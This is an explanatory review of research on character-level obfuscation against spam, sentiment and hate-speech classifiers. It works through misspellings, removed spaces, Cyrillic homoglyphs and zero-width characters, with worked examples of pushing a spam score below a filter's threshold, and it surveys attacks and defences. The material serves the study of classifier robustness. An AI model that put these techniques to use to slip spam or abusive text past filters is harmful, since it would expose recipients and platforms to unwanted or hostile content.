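# Character-level obfuscation of text against spam and sentiment classifiers

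## How spam and sentiment classifiers read text, and who alters it

Character-level obfuscation means changing a few characters of a text so that a text classifier mislabels it while people still read it as the writer intended. A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed set. A spam filter separates unwanted advertisements and scams from legitimate mail, and a sentiment classifier separates favourable reviews from hostile ones. By 2002, spammers were already misspelling words to get past filters. Since about 2018, researchers have also written programs that search for the few characters to change in order to mislead a neural network.

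Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, give the example "gre4t pr1ces". Anyone who knows English can see that a seller is boasting about prices. A filter that searches for the words "great" and "prices" finds neither, and the altered strings may not appear in its records.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) swapped two letters in the film-review line "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" to make "beuatiful", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. People are harder to mislead this way. In a small study, participants recognized the original sentiment of 48 of 50 altered reviews that a classifier had mislabeled, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

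### From a string to a label

A computer stores a message as a string, a sequence of character codes. Before a classifier processes the string, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units that the model looks up. The model's vocabulary is the list of tokens it has entries for. All later steps use those entries, so a change of spelling affects the classifier's output only by changing the tokens.

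The whole path is easiest to follow in an old filter. The programmer Paul Graham described one that he ran on his own mail: Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, treated letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs as parts of tokens and every other character as a gap between them. He counted how often each token occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and turned the counts into a probability that a message containing the token was spam. For a new message the program picked the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lay furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combined them by Bayes' rule, which gives this kind of filter the name Bayesian:

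P = p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ))

The program sent messages with P above 0.9 to the spam folder. It assigned new tokens a spam probability of 0.4 because, as Graham put it, spam words "tend to be all too familiar".

Take a toy message in which only two words count, "prices" and "quality". In Graham's mail these had probabilities of about 0.936 and 0.892, and the formula combines them to 0.99, which is spam. Now write "pr1ces". If the filter has no entry for that spelling, 0.936 becomes 0.4, the combined value drops to 0.85, and the message passes. (Real messages offered the filter far more than two tokens, including those in the headers, so one misspelling would seldom have decided the matter.)

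Neural classifiers follow the same steps, but they represent each token in the vocabulary as an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Tokens that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. The network combines the embeddings of a text, usually taking their order into account, and computes a score for each label. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. This last step can be simple, as in two commercial services that Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested on text messages in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. OOPSpam returns a whole number from 0 to 6, and its maker recommends treating anything above 3 as spam. Spam Hunter uses a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 6. An alteration to the text succeeds if it moves the score across the threshold, even if it changes little else.

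What counts as a token differs from model to model, and much of the later research turns on the difference.

A word-level model has a vocabulary of whole words, typically tens of thousands of them. No list covers every name, typo and new coinage, so these models usually keep one entry for everything else. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) call this entry "out of vocabulary" or "unknown" in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*; the usual abbreviation is UNK. All missing words share its embedding, so the model cannot tell them apart.

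A character-level model treats each character as a token. Its vocabulary may have fewer than a hundred entries and still cover all ordinary English, but the model must learn from its training texts which sequences of letters matter.

Subword models fall between word-level and character-level models. Their tokenizers keep frequent words whole and split rare or unfamiliar ones into several tokens. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, works this way, and researchers have since adapted it to many kinds of classification. Some newer models work below the character level, reading the bytes in which computers store character codes.

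On unaltered film reviews, Pruthi and colleagues measured accuracies of 90.3% for BERT, 79.2% for a word-level network and 70.3% for a character-level one. BERT's lead probably comes more from the huge amount of text it was pretrained on than from its use of word pieces. A misspelling typically turns a word into UNK in a word-level model, an unusual run of word pieces in BERT, and an unusual run of characters in a character-level model.

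### What the attacker can do

In this literature, the attacker can change only the text. Gao and colleagues rule out changes to the model or its training data, even for an attacker who can inspect both. The altered text must still get its message across to a human reader, which researchers usually enforce by capping the number of changes, often counted as edit distance (the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another).

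That cap may not fit real attackers well. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted possible attackers by what they may submit. These range from attackers who must change a fixed input too slightly for anyone to notice to attackers who may submit anything. They placed email spammers near the unrestricted end, because a spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. They looked for a real system whose attackers needed indistinguishable changes and could not find a convincing one.

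Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) made the same complaint about research on text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They argued that much of it mixes up security with other aims, such as explaining models or producing extra training data, and that work claiming to be about security should use security tasks and the goals of real attackers.

Still, there is some justification for capping the number of edits. A spammer needs recipients to respond, and Graham put the response rate at 15 per million at best. Mangled text presumably lowers it further, so the spammer has a reason to keep the text legible even if the edits don't have to go unnoticed. The number of edits is a rough measure of how much legibility is lost.

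Attackers also differ in what they know about the classifier:

- In a white-box attack the attacker can read the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. From these it is possible to compute gradients, which tell how much the score would move for a tiny change in each part of the input.
- In a black-box attack the attacker can only submit texts and look at what comes back. Some systems return a score, which reveals whether an edit helped a little; others return only the label. Gilmer and colleagues add that there may be a limit on the number of queries.

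Gao and colleagues consider the black-box case more realistic because companies run their classifiers on their own servers and show users only the results. Their example is Google's Perspective API, which let anyone type in a comment and see a rating of how toxic it was.

Early spammers often found it hard to learn whether a filter had caught their mail. One source of feedback was the "web bug", an element in a message that contacts the sender's server when the recipient opens it. In his talk slides (Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*), John Graham-Cumming, then research director of the anti-spam task force at the security company Sophos, described a version that used a silent background sound and urged buyers to ask whether their filter blocked web bugs. Paul Graham wanted every user to have a filter trained on that user's own mail, which would make guessing harder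 still, because a message tuned against one user's filter might not pass another's.

### Misspelled spam before neural networks

Around 2003, many anti-spam products still searched for telltale words. Erlanger (2004) recalled in *Spam War*, an article for the trade magazine eWeek, how spammers evaded these products with commas, spaces and exclamation points. A program that searches for an exact word misses it if a single stray character is inserted in the middle.

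Bayesian filters were supposed to defeat misspellings because they could learn them too. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that in Graham's own mail, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" one of 0.9998. Legitimate correspondents hardly ever write "V1agra", so once the filter had seen a few examples, the misspelling was stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Graham concluded that the trick works only for a spammer who is the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message. He noted that the gap was wider for him than it would be for most people because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned Viagra.

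Lee and Ng were less confident in retraining. They argued that there are practically unlimited ways to disguise a word, and that no standard learning program can be trained on all of them in a reasonable time. In actual spam, they had found "mortgage" written as "mort gage", "mo>rtglage" and "mor;tg2age".

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Graham's argument holds for spellings that many spammers share or reuse, while Lee and Ng had in mind a program that produces a new spelling every time. Graham's catch rate of over 99.7% does not settle the disagreement, since his filter also used headers and web links, which are unaffected by misspelled words.

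Graham-Cumming examined 28 million messages collected from July 2003 to April 2004 by Sophos's "honeypots", addresses that exist only to attract spam. Some form of trickery appeared in 80% of them, most of it involving the HTML code that controls how a message looks. Simple tricks with the letters of words, such as asterisks, spaces or accents, appeared in 20%. But the share of messages without any tricks was growing, and he said some spammers had realised that trickery made their mail easier to spot.

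Lee and Ng tried to recover the spammer's intended text before the filter ran. They used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assumes an unseen sequence behind a visible one. Here the unseen sequence was the intended text, letter by letter, and the visible one was the text that arrived. The model contained a dictionary of 45,475 words, with their frequencies in a large body of email. It allowed for missing letters and for junk characters between letters, and it estimated how likely one character was to replace another from how similar the two look or sound. These estimates let it handle substitutions that did not appear in its 160 lines of training spam. A search procedure then picked the most probable intended line.

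On 606 further lines of real spam, the program restored 796 of 849 obfuscated words, or 94%. Its success rate was highest for added characters (96%) and lowest for substituted ones (91%). It misread a disguised version of "luckily for you we can guarantee" as "the cuban guarantee". It also tended to replace names with words from its dictionary, so that "kournikova" became "our nikolai". Lee and Ng counted restored words but did not measure how much more spam a filter would catch if the program processed the text first. The program handled 240 characters a second. Slides from a talk that the trade journal Virus Bulletin hosts dismissed that speed as too slow for a company's mail server.

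A simpler approach is to skip the restoration and treat any sign of obfuscation as a sign of spam. Lee and Ng tried this and got 70% accuracy from a simple classifier that used features such as the number of non-letters inside words, and 84% from a more elaborate version. The same signs also appear in ordinary email, which is full of typos, emoticons, strange web addresses and words that aren't in any dictionary.

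By 2007 spammers could replace letters with far more than digits and punctuation. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to the characters of most of the world's scripts, includes many that look nearly the same as a Latin letter. *Fighting unicode-obfuscated spam* (Liu and Stamm, 2007) showed how easily such characters got a message past SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. Spammers were drawn to these characters partly because they had been hiding text in pictures, and filters had begun to flag messages that consisted mostly of a picture. Liu and Stamm built a prototype that converted the variants of a message to one common form, so that SpamAssassin's existing rules could work on the result. *WordAdjust* (Sørensen and Larsen, 2008) presented another front end for SpamAssassin, which dealt with Unicode substitutes, scrambled letters and deliberate misspellings together.

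The practice has continued after all these tools fell out of use. *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on risky text messages, treats it as a current problem that is particularly bad in Chinese, where senders can swap a character for one that sounds or looks similar, or alter its components.

### Two tasks and their data

Studies often report results for spam filtering and sentiment analysis in the same table, though the two have little in common as security problems. Spammers earn money from each message that gets through, and they were altering text long before anyone used altered text to attack a neural network. It is hard to name anyone who profits when a program mistakes a positive film review for a negative one. Researchers use reviews because the data are public and the correct label is usually clear. Pruthi and colleagues gave a further reason, which is that changing one or two characters does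 not change the correct label.

A spammer wants only one kind of error, spam classified as legitimate, while a test on reviews normally counts label changes in both directions. Filters are also lenient by design, since most users would rather see some spam than lose a legitimate message. Graham thought losing a legitimate message was worse by an order of magnitude, so he counted each appearance of a word in legitimate mail twice and required a probability above 0.9 to mark a message as spam. This leniency helps the attacker, as in the toy message above, which got through with a spam probability of 0.85.

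But a spammer has to keep the link or telephone number working, so Salman and colleagues did not let their misspelling attacks change either. Phone networks and apps may also check the sender's reputation and the links in a message, so an experiment on wording alone tests only one layer of a filter.

Four collections of text recur in the experiments:

- Enron is a set of emails for spam detection. The legitimate ones come from the mailboxes of employees of the American energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and the spam comes from other sources of roughly the same period.
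- IMDB consists of full-length film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, often several paragraphs long. Pruthi and colleagues used 54,000 of them, with a vocabulary of more than 78,000 words.
- Rotten Tomatoes, or MR for "movie reviews", has 10,662 single sentences from reviews on the site of that name, half of them positive and half negative.
- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) adds finer human ratings to sentences from film reviews. Most attack papers use a version with only positive and negative labels.

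SST is based on the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, so success against both is closer to one test result than two. Length also matters, because the sentiment of a sentence from either set may depend on one adjective, as in the "beautiful" example, while an IMDB review tends to repeat its opinion in several places.

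## Misspellings and split words: what they do to the model's input

Seven simple edits recur in the research on misspelled text. An attacker can swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert one, or substitute one letter for another. A stricter kind of substitution allows only a letter next to the original on the keyboard, as in typing mistakes. The attacker can also split a word by inserting a space, or join two words by removing the space between them.

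### The tokens each edit leaves

The table applies each edit to the word "refinance", which is followed by "now" in the last row. The subword column uses a toy vocabulary containing the whole words "refinance" and "now", the piece "ref" for the start of a word, the pieces "in" and "ance" for later positions, and each individual letter. Like BERT's tokenizer, the tokenizer takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest.

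| Edit | Text | Word-level | Subword | Character-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | refinance | refinance | refinance | r e f i n a n c e |
| Swap | refniance | UNK | ref, n, i, ance | r e f n i a n c e |
| Deletion | refnance | UNK | ref, n, ance | r e f n a n c e |
| Insertion | refinnance | UNK | ref, in, n, ance | r e f i n n a n c e |
| Substitution | refixance | UNK | ref, i, x, ance | r e f i x a n c e |
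| Neighbouring key | refimance | UNK | ref, i, m, ance | r e f i m a n c e |
| Inserted space | refi nance | UNK, UNK | ref, i, n, ance | r e f i (space) n a n c e |
| Removed space | refinancenow | UNK | refinance, n, o, w | r e f i n a n c e n o w |

A word-level model replaces a misspelled word with the same unknown-word token (UNK), whichever letter the attacker changed. A subword model splits the word into fragments that differ from one misspelling to the next. A character-level model keeps nearly all the original tokens, although a deletion or insertion shifts every later letter by one place.

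Real subword tokenizers behave much like the toy one. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) replaced the last letter of "inspire" in a film-review sentence with "d", its neighbour on the keyboard. BERT's tokenizer split "inspird" into "ins", "pi" and "rd", none of which relates to inspiration. Adding a letter at the end can do much less harm. For example, "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "ness" and "s".

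The fragments also depend on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares how several tokenizers split "doctro", a typo for "doctor". Multilingual BERT's tokenizer produces "doc" and "tro", GPT-4o's produces "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's produces "do", "ct" and "ro". ByT5, which works on bytes, receives the same six letters as for "doctor", with the last two swapped.

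Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, argued that such fragments are of little use to BERT. BERT splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e", and they held that no combination of these three pieces' embeddings comes close to the embedding of "nature". Their claim is about the model's input, and later layers can repair some of the damage, as experiments on larger language models show below.

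### A toy spam classifier

Losing a word helps a spammer only if the replacement looks more innocent than the original. Suppose a word-level classifier gives each token a weight, adds up the weights and a fixed number called the bias, and converts the sum z into a spam probability with the logistic function:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Let "free" have a weight of +2.0, "refinance" +1.5 and UNK +0.3, with a bias of −1.5. The message "free refinance" has z = 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, so its spam probability is 0.88. If the sender misspells both words, z = 0.3 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.9 and the probability falls to 0.29, so the message passes a filter with a threshold of 0.5. Misspelling only one word would not be enough, because the probability would be 0.57 with only "free" misspelled and 0.69 with only "refinance" misspelled.

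UNK might instead have a weight of +1.0 if most of the unknown words in the training mail came from spam. With the other weights unchanged, the same two misspellings would lower the spam probability only to 0.62, and the filter would still catch the message. It would miss the message if UNK's weight were below 0.75.

Edits to spaces change the number of unknown tokens as well:

| Text | Tokens | P if UNK is +0.3 | P if UNK is +1.0 |
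|---|---|---|---|
| free refinance | free, refinance | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| fere refniance | UNK, UNK | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| fr ee refi nance | UNK, UNK, UNK, UNK | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| freerefinance | UNK | 0.23 | 0.38 |

When unknown words count strongly towards spam, splitting words makes this message look worse than the original, because each half adds another UNK. Removing the space gets it through under either setting. So the attack depends on what the unknown token means to the model, and training settles that. (The 0.4 that Graham's filter assigned to new words played the same part.)

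A trained network can associate the unknown token (UNK) strongly with one label. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, found an example while testing whether hate speech classifiers could correctly label tweets that were offensive but not hateful. One classifier got 89% of these tweets right, while four others got between 23% and 40%. Its success was an accident of its small vocabulary. On average, more than 40% of the words in a test sentence were outside that vocabulary, and the classifier had learned to associate UNK with harmless text. Gao and colleagues measured how strongly the unknown token was associated with one label in the Enron spam data.

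### Why misspellings never run out

The English alphabet has 26⁷ possible seven-letter strings, about 8 billion. The IMDB vocabulary that Pruthi and colleagues used has 78,470 words, and even if all of them had seven letters, only about one string in 100,000 would be in that vocabulary. This supports Lee and Ng's doubts about training a filter on every disguise.

An attacker needs strings that people will still recognise, which greatly narrows the choice but leaves many options. If the first and last letters of "beautiful" stay fixed, there are 6 ways to swap neighbouring letters, 7 ways to delete a letter, 201 distinct results of inserting one, and 175 of substituting one. That makes 389 spellings, each one edit away from the original.

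Short words are less safe for the attacker to change, because the result is often another word. That word can also mislead a model. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in the unfinished sentence "The number of days in a week is", 6 of 14 language models no longer chose the right answer, although "weak" is an ordinary word with its own token.

Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer is more likely to keep a misspelling such as "teh" as a single token if it appears often in the text used to build the tokenizer. A model can then learn that token, as Graham's filter learned "V1agra".

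### One or two chosen characters

Pruthi and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by choosing the edit. They trained four sentiment classifiers on SST sentences. Three were BiLSTMs, which process a sentence forwards and backwards. One of these took whole words as input, another took characters, and the third took both. The fourth classifier was BERT, which takes word pieces.

The attack could swap, delete or insert letters, or replace a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. It did not change the first or last letter of a word, because psychological studies had found that people can read text with jumbled inner letters. It also skipped stopwords (common words such as "the") and words shorter than four letters.

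For the one-character attack, the program tried every permitted edit in the sentence until one changed the label. For the two-character attack, it kept the single edit that had most reduced the model's confidence, then tried every permitted edit to the remaining words. This takes much less computation than testing every pair but can miss the best one, so a full search might have lowered accuracy further.

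The measure of robustness reflects the exhaustive search. Write A(s) for the set of altered versions of a sentence s, C for the classifier and y for the correct label. Then

R = E_s [ min over s′ in A(s) of 1(C(s′) = y) ]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E_s is the average over sentences. A sentence counts as correct only if the classifier labels every altered version correctly. Pruthi and colleagues call this a worst case, since a real attacker may get only a few queries. A single word like "beautiful" already offers more than 200 versions under their rules.

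| Input to the classifier | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |

After one edit, BERT was less accurate than the simple word-level network. Accuracy on a two-label task can fall below the 50% expected from random guessing because the attacker picks whichever version of the text the classifier gets wrong.

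Models that read word pieces or characters were easier to attack than word-level models, even though they still see most of a misspelled word. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different inputs an attacker can produce. Against a word-level model, nearly every edit to "beautiful" produces UNK, so if UNK does not change the label, the attacker has little else to try. The other models treat each new spelling as a new input, which gives the attacker more chances to find one that changes the label.

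Their figures for the separate kinds of edit fit this explanation well. Insertion offers by far the most variants, followed by neighbouring keys (about 30 for "beautiful"), with deletions and swaps well behind. The character-level network's accuracy under a one-character attack falls in that order:

| Edit allowed | Characters | Word pieces (BERT) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 53.6% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
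| Deletion | 48.8% | 59.2% | 63.7% |
| Neighbouring key | 40.8% | 54.3% | 60.2% |
| Insertion | 33.8% | 46.2% | 60.0% |

The choice of edit makes little difference to the word-level network, which is expected if nearly all edits produce the same token. Its best and worst rows differ by 4 points, compared with 18 for BERT and 20 for the character-level network.

BERT differs from the other classifiers in much more than its tokens, so comparing it with them proves little about tokenization. The three BiLSTM networks make a fairer comparison. One edit lowered accuracy by 26% of its original value in the word-level network, 30% in the combined network and 54% in the character-level network.

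### Sensitivity: counting the attacker's options

Pruthi and colleagues turned this idea into a measure. They developed it for classifiers protected by a word-recognition program, which guesses the intended words before the classifier runs. (How much that defence recovers is a matter for the section on defences.) Let W be the recognition program and V the step that converts its output into the classifier's input. For a sentence s with n altered versions s′₁ to s′ₙ,

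S = E_s [ (number of different results among V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))) / n ]

The sensitivity, S, was estimated by picking one random word in each sentence, generating every misspelling of a given kind, and counting how many different inputs reached the classifier.

The first table, for example, involves no recognition program. The swap, deletion, insertion and substitution in "refinance" produce four spellings, which all give the word-level model the same input, so its sensitivity is 1/4. The subword and character-level models each get four different inputs, so their sensitivity is 1.

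In the experiment, if one version of the recognition program could not identify a word, it passed the word to the classifier unchanged. With this version, sensitivity across all four kinds of edit was 11.3% for a word-level classifier and 30.3% for classifiers that use characters or word pieces. For insertions alone, it was 0.8% and 19.2%, respectively.

Sensitivity measures how many different inputs an attacker can produce, not how much harm each one does, so a model with high sensitivity could still be safe if it labelled them all correctly. Pruthi and colleagues nevertheless found that among their defences, which all had fairly low error rates, sensitivity generally mattered more for robustness than how accurately the program restored words.

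### Which word the typo falls in

Sun and colleagues studied how much a typo's effect on BERT depends on where it falls. They ranked the words in each SST sentence by the gradient of the model's error and called the words with the largest gradients informative. They then put typos in the most informative words, the least informative words, or words picked at random.

| Typos allowed | Most informative words | Least informative words | Random words |
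|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 89.0% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

(Another table in the paper has 70.3% instead of 69.0%.) A single typo in an informative word did more damage than ten in the words that mattered least. Beyond seven typos, the first column stops falling because the program kept choosing informative words it had already misspelled. Random placement eventually did more harm, although those typos were not wholly random. The procedure tries several typos for the chosen word and looks for one that changes the label, which presumably explains how accuracy could fall so far below 50%.

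Insertion was the least harmful edit in this experiment, whereas Pruthi and colleagues found it the most harmful. The results probably differ because the two studies allowed different letters to be inserted. Sun and colleagues permitted only mistakes a typist might make, such as "applee" for "apple", which BERT may split into pieces that still include "apple". Pruthi's program could insert any letter anywhere inside the word.

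Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos in 100 sentences. With one typo per sentence, people noticed it in about 16 sentences when it was in the most informative word and about 20 when it was in the least informative. With up to five typos, the figures were 19 and 41. The gap may be larger partly because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, which would leave fewer typos in the sentences where it succeeded. Still, people seem to notice typos in very common words most easily. They readily spotted "ut's" for "it's" at the start of a review, but that typo didn't change BERT's label.

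### Random typos do much less harm

Ordinary typing mistakes aren't chosen to fool a classifier. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, trained several models on clean SST sentences and tested them on sentences with simulated typing errors. BERT's accuracy was 92.3% on clean text, 89.9% at a typo rate of 5%, and 84.2% at 20%. Even at 40% it was 73.5%, far above the 45.8% to which Pruthi and colleagues lowered accuracy with one well-chosen character edit. The experiments differ in their details, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

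Tang and colleagues also found that, at the 40% typo rate, the fragments increased BERT's token count by 29.8% over clean text. Under the same typos, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design, fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites a larger accuracy loss of 30% for RoBERTa in sentiment analysis, so the figures depend a good deal on the kind and amount of noise.

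PIXEL-base, which processes a picture of the text and has no tokenizer, was the most stable of the accurate models in Tang's comparison. Its accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 82.6%, but it was less accurate than RoBERTa even at the highest typo rate and much harder to train.

Gröndahl and colleagues found character-level models more robust than word-level models, but Pruthi and colleagues reported the opposite a year later. The difference between chosen and random edits helps to explain this apparent contradiction. Gröndahl and colleagues used a program that altered the text by fixed rules, without querying the classifier. They measured the effect by the F1 score for the hateful class, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most hateful comments and raises few false alarms.

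| Alteration | Two character-level classifiers | Five word-level classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43 to 0.76 |
| Swapped letters | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.40 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Inserted spaces | 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| Removed spaces | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Here the character-level classifiers benefited from the letters that survived, since most short runs of characters stay the same after an edit. An attacker who searches can look for the one spelling where those runs mislead the model. So both results can hold, and a claim that one kind of model is "more robust" needs to come with a description of the attacker. (The two groups also learned from different data: Wikipedia comments for the character-level classifiers, tweets for the others.)

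### Removed spaces

Removing every space was the most damaging alteration in Gröndahl's experiment. A word-level model treats the whole comment as one word that is not in its vocabulary and replaces it with a single UNK token. Every comment therefore becomes the same input and gets the same label. All five word-level classifiers almost always labeled these comments harmless.

If the classifiers had associated the unknown-word token (UNK) with the class they flag, they would have flagged every text whose spaces had been removed. Gröndahl and colleagues guarded against this by appending "love" as a separate token, which gave the model one recognisable, friendly word. With the spaces removed and "love" added, the word-level classifiers had F1 scores between 0.00 and 0.01. They admit that text without spaces is noticeably harder to read, but argue that readers can recover the message with effort.

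Adding examples without spaces to the training data could hardly help a word-level model, because it could recognise such a comment only if exactly the same one had been in the training data. The same training restored the two character-level classifiers to their original performance.

Subword models have an advantage because their tokenizers can often find familiar words inside the long string, as the toy tokenizer found "refinance". Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, identically except for the tokenizer, and tested them on simple multiple-choice questions, such as one about the capital of France. Averaged over the models, removing spaces from the English questions reduced accuracy by 17% of its original value. Deleted characters reduced it by 13%, general typos by 15% and keyboard errors by 18%.

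ByT5's tokenizer did no better than average on English typos (17%) or keyboard errors (19%), but somewhat better on deletions (9%). The English set has only 40 basic questions, so small differences between tokenizers mean little. Still, the figures don't support the idea that working with bytes makes a model immune to misspelling.

### Misspellings that people write

People who disguise their words online misspell them more inventively than programs, which follow rules. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Ye and colleagues (2023) collected such spellings from social media and other public texts into a database of more than two million tokens, sorted by sound into more than 400,000 groups.

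Some spellings, such as "suic1de", hide a sensitive word. Others add a comment, as in "democRATs" and "repubLIEcans". People also put hyphens inside words ("vac-cine"), repeat letters ("dirrrty") and replace letters with others that sound alike. Le and colleagues found no fixed rules behind many of these variants and concluded that a program would have trouble generating all of them.

To find variants of a word, the system looks for tokens that sound and look like it. It gives each token a sound code using a version of Soundex, an old name-matching method, that treats "1" as "l" and "@" as "a". It then keeps the tokens that share the word's code and are within a small edit distance of it, three by default.

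If a filter converts text to lower case before looking up tokens, "democRATs" becomes "democrats" and the capitals have no effect. "RepubLIEcans" remains misspelled because it contains an extra letter.

Le and colleagues also used the database to alter texts, which they then submitted to commercial services. The accuracy of Google's Perspective API dropped by nearly 10% when they altered a quarter of the input. Unlike Pruthi and colleagues, they picked the words and their new spellings at random.

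The odd spellings can also be evidence of negative sentiment, which a classifier that had learned them could use. In a search of Twitter posts from November 2021, 67% of those containing "democrats" were negative in tone. When the search also included the variant spellings, the figure was 87%. For "vaccine", it rose from 46% to 61%.

### How language models rebuild a misspelled word

Large language models often process misspelled text correctly even though their tokenizers break it into fragments, and researchers have recently begun to trace how. The models pass tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. If a model has identified the word the fragments stand for, the hidden state of the last fragment should resemble that word's embedding.

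In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested how the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, represents split and misspelled words. They took words that normally form a single token and split them into several. In the best layer, the hidden state of the last piece was closest to the correct word in more than 80% of cases. When they misspelled the words by swapping, deleting or inserting a character, the figure was about 40%. For a third of the misspelled words, no layer produced a match.

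A model can also fail to recognize a word split into correctly spelled fragments. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that Llama 2 rebuilds "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced" but not from "advance" and "d", even though the second split leaves more of the word intact. After the second split, the model predicted "raft" and similar endings, as if the "d" had begun a new word.

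They traced most of the process to the second layer. Its attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, carries a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one. Another part of the layer then combines that signal with the last piece to form something close to the whole word. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models, spread over one to ten layers.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed models correctly spelled questions one character at a time. On a set of easy science questions, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lost only 3.5 points of accuracy, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lost 35.8. In both models, the hidden states came to resemble the original tokens. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers removed that resemblance in the early layers,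 so the models seem to rely on the rebuilt words. But the number of words a model rebuilds is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it keeps. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 recovered fewer tokens than Llama 3.2 on the same questions and lost only 2.3 points.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) studied misspellings in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They asked models to name a word from its dictionary definition, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of the definition. Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters answered every question correctly before the change, and 86%, 93% and 95% correctly after it.

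The researchers then switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most specifically to typos. The smallest model's accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference. But its accuracy on correctly spelled definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so the neurons that help the model with typos apparently contribute a lot to processing correctly spelled words too.

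## Look-alike and invisible characters

Some edits change the model's input but, unlike misspellings, leave the displayed text looking the same or nearly the same. These edits work because people read the shapes on the screen, while software compares the numbers that encode the characters.

### Codes and shapes

Programmers write a character's Unicode number, or code point, as "U+" followed by digits in base 16. The Latin letter "a" is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter "а" is U+0430. A font supplies a shape, called a glyph, for each code point, and most fonts use identical glyphs for these two letters. Characters with different code points and the same or nearly the same shape are called homoglyphs.

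Unicode deliberately encodes some look-alike characters separately. "Unicode encodes characters, not glyphs," according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions*, and merging everything that looks alike would break ordinary text processing. For example, Latin "B" and Greek "Β" look the same in most fonts, but their lower-case forms are "b" and "β".

Unicode enlarged an existing problem. The earliest case that Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) could find, in *Bad Characters*, dates from July 2000, when scammers collected PayPal passwords at "paypaI.com", with a capital "I" in place of the lowercase "l". The scammers needed only the letters on an English keyboard.

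Some code points have no visible glyph. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks where a line may break and takes up no room. Other invisible characters control how neighbouring letters join. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "names of" without the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, and "a letter" with it. These characters serve no such purpose inside an English word, which normally looks the same with or without them.

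The toy tokenizer from the previous section shows what both tricks do to "refinance", assuming that any character other than the letters a to z becomes UNK. "(ZWSP)" stands for a zero-width space. The last column counts bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for Unicode text, which uses one byte for a Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a zero-width space.

| Text | Word-level | Subword | Character-level | Bytes |
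|---|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | refinance | refinance | r e f i n a n c e | 9 |
| refinаnce (Cyrillic "а") | UNK | ref, in, UNK, n, c, e | r e f i n UNK n c e | 10 |
| refin(ZWSP)ance | UNK | ref, in, UNK, ance | r e f i n UNK a n c e | 12 |

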